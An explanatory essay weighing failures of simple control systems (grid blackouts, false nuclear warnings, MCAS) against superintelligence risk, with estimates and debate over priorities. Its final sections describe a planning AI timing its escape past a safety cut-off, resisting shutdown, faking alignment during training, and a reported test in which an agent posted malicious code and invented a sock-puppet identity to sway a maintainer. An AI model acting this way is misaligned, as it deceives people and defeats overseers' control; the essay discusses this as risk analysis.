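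Restarting the grid would get harder the longer the outage lasted. Substations use batteries to operate their breakers when the power is out, and the batteries usually run down within hours or a few days. Water pumps and sewage plants need electricity, and their backup generators need diesel. Fuel depots and filling stations need electricity to pump diesel, so each shortage makes the other worse.

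The Texas power grid came close to total collapse in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power plants and gas wells. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, relays could have begun disconnecting more generators to protect them. Operators prevented this by cutting off millions of customers. They also cut off some gas facilities that supplied power plants, because the facilities' owners had not registered them as critical. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. The grid operator said a full collapse might have lasted weeks or longer.

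Two real blackouts give a rough idea of how many people a long one could kill. If $N$ people lose power for $t$ days and $m$ is the number of extra deaths per person per day, the total is $N m t$. In New York in 2003, 90 extra deaths in a city of eight million over two days gives an $m$ of about 5.6 per million. For the whole United States over 90 days, this means

$$340{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0000056 \times 90 \approx 170{,}000$$

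extra deaths. The second case is Puerto Rico, where some customers had no power for about eleven months after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in the first six months, in a population of about 3.3 million. The same proportion of the American population would be about 300,000.

Both figures could be far too low, because New York still had running water in most buildings and the mainland sent supplies to Puerto Rico. Shortages of food, clean water and medicine would probably raise the death rate as the weeks passed. But the hurricane itself caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico, and power would probably return to parts of a damaged grid within days or weeks.

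William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, gave a much higher estimate at a congressional hearing in 2008. He was asked about a novel in which nine tenths of Americans die within a year of losing electricity, and he said this was in the correct range. He reasoned that a rural economy without modern infrastructure could support only about 30 million people. His estimate is a poor guide to an accidental blackout because it assumes almost no repairs or help from abroad for a year. A death toll in the hundreds of thousands is more plausible, and one in the millions is possible if the repairs fail.

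### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, data from a test that simulated a large Soviet missile attack appeared on live American warning displays. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

The next false warnings came on 3 and 6 June 1980. The warning center continuously sent test messages reporting zero missiles, in the same format as a real warning. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so command posts saw reports of 2 missiles, then 220 or 2,200. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers concluded that the warning was false because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors showed no missiles.

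On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust and reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and because ground radars had not confirmed the launch. If he had reported an attack, other officers and political leaders would still have had to decide on a response, so his report was not the only thing preventing a war.

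The computers in these cases could only report an attack, and people decided what to do about the report. That does not show that people are reliable. If people catch $n$ false warnings out of $n$, a rate $p$ of believing them is consistent with the record, at 99% confidence, as long as

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.01$$

For the four warnings above, $p$ could be as high as 68%. A 1980 Senate report counted 147 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. If officers were equally likely to catch each false alarm, catching all 147 would put $p$ below about 3%, but most of these alarms were probably much easier to dismiss than those of 1979 and 1980.

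*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that nuclear forces have used rule-based automation for decades and that no known war has begun by accident. The paper warns that such systems often perform poorly in new situations and that officers may trust them too much in a crisis. A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate would be most likely to accept these risks. But the paper argues that well-designed automation could give leaders more time to decide. More time would probably have helped in all these cases, because the officers recognized the errors by checking other evidence.

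### From accident to extinction

In 2008, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that an event that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion in damage would count as a global catastrophe, but one that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion in damage would not.

The 737 MAX crashes, the Deepwater Horizon spill and Fukushima were all catastrophes in the ordinary sense. The large blackouts were too, if mass disruption counts. Taum Sauk and Buncefield could have been much worse at a busier time of day or year, but the harm would have stayed local. No accident in the table comes near either threshold for a global catastrophe. Fukushima, by far the most expensive, would have had to cost about 50 times as much to reach one.

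A months-long American blackout could cross the cost threshold before the death threshold. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so losing most of that output for four or five months would cost around $10 trillion. Reaching 10 million deaths would take at least 30 times the toll estimated from the Puerto Rican figures, or similar blackouts on several continents. A simple control failure could contribute to such an event, but would probably spread that far only in combination with a solar storm, a war or a deliberate attack.

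A false warning that led to nuclear war could kill many more people. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked the sunlight. Other scientists think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a war with far fewer deaths would be a global catastrophe. The faulty machine would be only the first cause, since the war would also depend on people having built the weapons, kept them ready to launch and believed the warning.

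No failure of a simple control system plausibly threatens extinction by itself. An aircraft, a well or a reactor cannot harm everyone, however badly its controls fail. Even a worldwide blackout would leave many survivors, because roughly 700 million people live without electricity and many others grow much of their own food. The least implausible path to extinction would involve nuclear weapons, but even Xia and colleagues' worst case leaves roughly a billion people alive. Some of those survivors might die in later wars or epidemics, and nobody can rule out that a collapse on this scale would end in extinction.

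## The argument for attention alongside superintelligence

Some writers who bring up superstupidity want people to worry about simple machines instead of superintelligence. Others leave room for both concerns, including Achenbach, who offered wells and reactors only as a nearer worry. The first position is much harder to defend because it requires showing that superintelligence deserves little attention, while the second requires showing only that more work on simple controls would be worth the effort.

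### Worrying about simple machines instead

In 2015, Quentin Hardy came close to arguing that artificial stupidity deserves attention instead of superintelligence. His New York Times article, reprinted by TimesLIVE as *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence*, suggests that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were focused on the wrong threat. But his example of artificial stupidity, a machine that buries the world in paper clips, is Bostrom's example of a dangerous superintelligence. Two of the scientists quoted in support, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, also worry about superintelligence. Hardy was arguing against the idea of a conscious machine that decides to kill people, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require.

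Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, wrote *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* in reply to Hawking. Bishop gave three reasons why no computer will match the human mind. A program can answer questions about a story without understanding it. If running a program made a robot conscious, almost everything would be conscious, including a cup of tea. And according to the physicist Roger Penrose, mathematicians have insights that no computation can reproduce. Even if all of this is right, it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is, because an AI system that disabled a power grid would do the same harm whether or not it understood or felt anything. Despite the title, Bishop accepts that AI may threaten humanity's existence without ever becoming smarter than people, for example if autonomous weapons on opposing sides rapidly escalate a crisis.

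Alan Bundy made the most careful case in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Communications of the ACM, 2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that each successful AI system was very good at one narrow task and useless at others. People who see a machine win at Go assume it is intelligent in general, and then trust it with tasks it fails at. Such machines are a threat "to individual humans, but not to humanity", unless somebody lets them launch weapons of mass destruction. In the 1980s Bundy was among the computer scientists who opposed the American "Star Wars" missile defense plan. The system would have had to act within seconds, too fast for a person to approve, and they thought it would most likely start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

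Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answered the point that intelligence has many dimensions by noting that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet survive only because people let them. Bundy's remaining argument was his forecast that general AI was a long way off, which he based on having "lived through too many AI hype cycles". The forecast was reasonable in 2017 but looks poor now. Without it, people's misplaced trust in simple machines is still a good reason to work on them, but doesn't justify ignoring capable ones.

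### The case for doing both

The argument for paying attention to simple control systems alongside superintelligence has five premises: these systems are failing now, their failures can be catastrophic, more effort would reduce the failures, too little effort goes into preventing them, and the work also helps with advanced AI.

Accident investigators have already established that the failures happen, and that one broken sensor can bring down an airliner. This premise has an advantage over any claim about superintelligence because it doesn't depend on a forecast. The failures kill few people, fewer than 500 a year even by the high estimate from news reports, and automation almost certainly saves more lives than that. This is a good argument for keeping automation, but it doesn't excuse faults that engineers could remove.

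Whether the failures are catastrophic depends on the threshold. None has come close to a global catastrophe, let alone extinction, so somebody who cares only about extinction can reject the premise. Few people are that strict, though, and governments already fund fire brigades to limit much smaller harms.

Much of the useful effort adds no equipment, which weakens the objection Perrow would raise, that added safeguards make a system more complex. The second vane that could have restrained MCAS was already on the aircraft, and the Spanish solar plants could have controlled voltage if the rules had required it. Diminishing returns are a more serious objection to more effort. If every airliner were as safe as the newest generation, at 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights, halving the rate would save about 105 lives a year, using the earlier figures of 35 million flights and 60 deaths per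 accident. That might be expensive, while disconnecting a small water company's pump controller from the internet is cheap.

The premise that these failures get too little effort is the weakest. Aviation and nuclear power have had dedicated regulators for decades. The FAA's budget is over $20 billion a year, although most of it pays for air traffic control, and the NRC's is about $1 billion. Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated in *Democratising Risk* that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, and not all of that concerned existential risk. Simple machines were clearly not the neglected subject in 2021, although AI companies and governments have spent far more on AI risk since then.

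Large budgets don't fix every weakness, though. The FAA approved MCAS, Spain had never fully tested how it would restart its grid, and US rules still let a blowout preventer pass its deadman test with one pod broken. Small water utilities have no regulator comparable to aviation's. So the premise holds only for particular gaps, not for simple control systems as a whole, and anyone arguing for more attention should say which gap they mean.

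The last premise, that the work helps with advanced AI, holds only in a limited sense. A better float switch does nothing to make an AI system pursue the right goals. It can only limit what the system, or a person misusing the system, can do through a pump. Weak controls are one route by which capable AI could cause physical harm, so closing that route has some value, but other routes would stay open.

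### A loss that cannot be undone

Bostrom puts superintelligence first because nobody recovers from extinction. Engineers made flying safe largely by investigating crashes and changing the next aircraft. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that this method fails for existential risks because learning from failure "becomes impossible by definition".

Bostrom also counts people who have not been born. In a 2013 paper he supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. With lifetimes of 100 years, that makes $10^{16}$ future lives. Reducing the chance of losing them by one in 100 million would then be worth

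$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

lives, or a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Bostrom concluded that anyone trying to benefit humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Russell's argument is about when to start. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody knows how long a solution would take. If a solution could take anything from 10 to 60 years, with every length equally likely, and the impact is 50 years away, starting now leaves a 20% chance of being too late, and waiting 20 years raises that to 60%.

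The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would deal with AI's risks. Russell answered that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent those failures. He added that accidents can also deprive people of a technology's benefits, noting that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. These points apply equally to relays and blowout preventers. Russell gives good reasons to work on superintelligence early, but none for diverting effort from other work.

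Bostrom's case depends on the danger being more than conceivable. According to Goertzel (2015), Bostrom's view in *Superintelligence* is that even a 1% chance of human-level AI arriving soon would justify careful attention. Goertzel, who builds AI systems and agrees with Bostrom on many points, objects that people often treat arguments showing only that a terrible outcome is possible as if they showed that it is likely. The difference matters a great deal when someone compares the two kinds of work numerically.

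### How the ranking depends on an estimate

Suppose that a government can fund one of two programs (all the figures are invented). The first improves control systems and prevents 200 deaths on average. The second slightly reduces the chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people. If it reduces the chance by one in 10 million, it prevents an average of

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = 800$$

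deaths, so it is the better choice. If it reduces the chance by only one in 100 million, it prevents 80, and the control systems should come first. The two programs are equally good at one in 40 million.

Nobody can measure the difference between a one-in-10-million risk and a one-in-100-million risk here. Researchers can count skidding accidents in cars with and without stability control, but they can't compare a thousand worlds with the second program to a thousand without it.

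It helps to divide the estimate into two parts. Let $R$ be the chance of the catastrophe without the program, and $f$ the fraction of that chance that the program removes. The program on superintelligence is better if

$$f R \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 > 200$$

| Chance of the catastrophe, $R$ | Fraction the program must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 40,000 |
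| 1 in 1 million | 2.5% |

Removing 2.5% of a global risk is an ambitious goal for one program, but removing one part in 40,000 seems fairly modest. People who disagree about priorities may therefore disagree mainly about $R$.

The program could also backfire. Some critics say that methods for making AI models follow instructions also made the models easier to sell, which sped up their development. If the program has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by one in 10 million and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, the expected number of deaths prevented falls by four-fifths, from 800 to 160, which is fewer than work on control systems would prevent. Work on simple systems can backfire too, as the zirconium added to the Fermi reactor did, but engineers usually find out when it has.

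Including Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives would make the ranking of the two programs less certain, because both totals would then consist almost entirely of guesses about tiny probabilities. Those lives far outnumber the 200 deaths, but the side effects of the first program could save some of them too. If better warning systems cut the chance of extinction through nuclear war by even one in a trillion, that would save 10,000 lives in expectation.

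The calculation also compares two particular programs, not whole budgets. A government that considers superintelligence the greater danger should still pay for cheap repairs to the grid once the best projects on superintelligence have enough money. Many of the people involved also can't switch fields; an engineer who knows how to set relays, for example, may have little to offer AI research.

### What has changed since 2015

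In 2015 most AI researchers thought it was too early to worry about superintelligence. Hardy found that practitioners generally did not think such machines were close. A program that had mastered one video game could not use what it had learned in another. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute, called computers "overgrown pencils". Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence* described the fear of machines escaping control as "not widely shared by AI researchers". However, Goertzel notes that most of the experts in surveys Bostrom cited expected human-level AI this century.

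The technical facts behind that confidence have changed. General-purpose models now write software, prove that programs won't crash, break into well-protected company networks and find their way around unfamiliar industrial equipment. Bundy's description of AI as a set of separate systems, each with one skill, is no longer accurate.

Some experts now give very high estimates of the danger from superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, recently joined OpenAI's board. He opened a series of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective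 as one person fighting the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the board member's estimate. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports another estimate, a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The second figure is probably higher because an AI system could have that power without using it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer for whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

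These estimates are personal judgments, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. Christiano said only that many people would be reasonably likely to die in a takeover, so it would be a mistake to treat 10% as the chance of 8 billion deaths. But even if the right figure were a hundred times smaller, or one in 1,000, the program on superintelligence would need to remove only one part in 40,000 of that risk.

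Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took a different view the same week in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organizations can change will limit the pace. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If reviewers start accepting papers by later agents, that would be evidence for a faster timetable like Christiano's.

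Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks and want it to become central. Resilience includes much of the work on simple controls, such as keeping a blackout small and restarting the grid afterward. But owners keep industrial controllers for decades, so if a takeover may be three years away, as Christiano's timetable allows, replacing old equipment will mostly come too late. In that case, only quick measures are worth much, such as taking controllers off the internet or turning the key that blocks changes to a safety program.

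### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes that demand.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,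 how likely these were or how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower the ratings for immediate harms, which people in all the groups considered more likely. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, some of which would seem to succeed by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.051$, where the usual limit is 0.05). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

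These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about how institutions divide their attention. A person can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has one front page, a funding agency has a fixed budget, and a graduate student has to pick one subject. The experiments also measured opinions just after reading, and the immediate harms they covered were mostly social ones like misinformation, not crashes or blackouts.

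Campaigners might even gain from talking about nearer dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not moved the public to sustained action. They cite evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health, and they say their own message tests confirm this.

### Proposals to join the two

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, has argued for years that people don't have to choose between addressing near-term and long-term threats from AI. Baum (2016) pointed out that some actions address both. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called those focused on near-term AI "presentists" and those focused on long-term AI "futurists". He proposed instead distinguishing people who develop AI for intellectual reasons from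 "societalists", who care about its effects on society. Baum listed three things that all societalists could work on together: persuading more AI researchers to care about those effects, designing safer systems, and developing policies that cover both periods.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of concerns should not be seen as disconnected, but by near-term concerns they mean issues like privacy and biased algorithms. These proposals would unite people who already study AI. They would do much less for someone who tests relays, except where AI operates or attacks the equipment.

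Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, include simple machines more directly. They argue that researchers have concentrated on single dramatic events, such as an asteroid impact or a hostile superintelligence, and neglected duller ways for civilization to fail. They write existential risk as a product:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

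Liu and colleagues define a hazard as an outside source of danger, a vulnerability as a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure as the extent to which the two meet. They treat Perrow's normal accidents as a hidden vulnerability in technology. At Taum Sauk, the missing spillway was a vulnerability, and the caretaker's family was exposed because they lived below the reservoir. Liu and colleagues also warn that a neat technical fix for one hazard may give governments an excuse to ignore the rest.

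The formula is a useful reminder that halving any one factor halves the risk, whatever the hazard. It works less well for superintelligence, because the three factors would not be independent. Unlike an asteroid, a capable AI system could search for vulnerabilities and encourage people to depend on it, which would increase their exposure.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh discusses harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and surveillance, but repeated blackouts could weaken a society in a similar way.

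Small disruptions don't have to add up, though, because people also repair things. Let $g_n$ be the amount of resilience that a society has lost by year $n$, on a scale from 0 to 100 points. If new disruptions cost $d$ points a year and repairs restore a fraction $r$ of what is missing, then

$$g_{n+1} = (1-r)\,g_n + d$$

and the loss settles at $d/r$. With $d = 4$ and $r = 20\%$ it settles at 20 points, which may be quite tolerable. If repairs slow to 5% a year, the same disruptions lead to a loss of 80 points. So an accumulative catastrophe needs slow repair as well as frequent harm. The record with simple controls is mixed. Regulators and companies fixed many of the faults behind the major accidents, but for decades owners have been connecting controllers to networks faster than they have secured them.

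Another difficulty is showing that a collapse would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one route to extinction as a chain in which an AI-related hazard has serious effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. The paper argues that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI could cause severe disruption is not proof that it could cause extinction. The chain also suggests that engineers who work on simple controls could contribute most to the longer-term problem by applying what they already know about stopping failures from spreading and restoring service.

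### Which engineering lessons apply to a system that plans

The lesson about requirements applies well to superintelligence. Russell argues that the standard way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, is "simply bad engineering" because nobody can specify the objective completely. MCAS had the same defect on a small scale. But MCAS could only move the stabilizer, so engineers could examine everything it might do wrong. A system that plans can combine actions in ways that nobody listed, and a method such as STPA, which checks control actions one at a time, would miss many of these combinations.

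A separate cut-off is also still worth having, but its reliability figures no longer apply. The 4.4% chance of failure for a device with yearly tests holds only if the emergency comes at a random time. A system that could see the state of the device, and wanted to get past it, would wait until it broke. Over ten years, the chance that it breaks at least once is

$$1 - e^{-0.876} \approx 58\%$$

A second, independent device would reduce the chance of a moment when both are broken to about 7%. That is a big improvement, but the figure was only 0.26% for an emergency at a random time. Russell similarly argues that a superintelligent machine would foresee that someone might switch it off and take steps to prevent it.

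Independent checks remain valuable too, but a system that plans can defeat them even when they really are independent. According to Field, Christiano described a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and supported the request, so the maintainer seemed to be hearing from two people.

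A long record of safe operation is weaker evidence of safety for an advanced AI system than for a simple controller. Statistical testing relies on a system behaving in use as it did in the test, which is a reasonable assumption for a pump controller that gets the same inputs. But Grey and Segerie describe how an AI system might appear to share its developers' goals during training and reveal different ones once it is deployed. If a system can detect that it is being tested, a million hours without a failure may show only that it behaves well in tests.

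Human takeover is already a weak safeguard for simple automation, and it gets weaker with a more capable system because the person may not understand what the system is doing even with plenty of time. Hinton said in Toronto that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Bundy suggests that AI systems should recognize when a task is outside their competence and ask for help, which is more promising for the systems in use today. But the Air France 447 crash suggests that the person who has to help also needs practice.

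Preparations for recovery carry over with the least change, because they depend little on what caused the damage. Spare transformers, charged substation batteries and staff who can run a plant by hand are useful after a storm, a software fault or an attack by an AI system. They would be much less useful if an attacking AI system were still working against the repairs.
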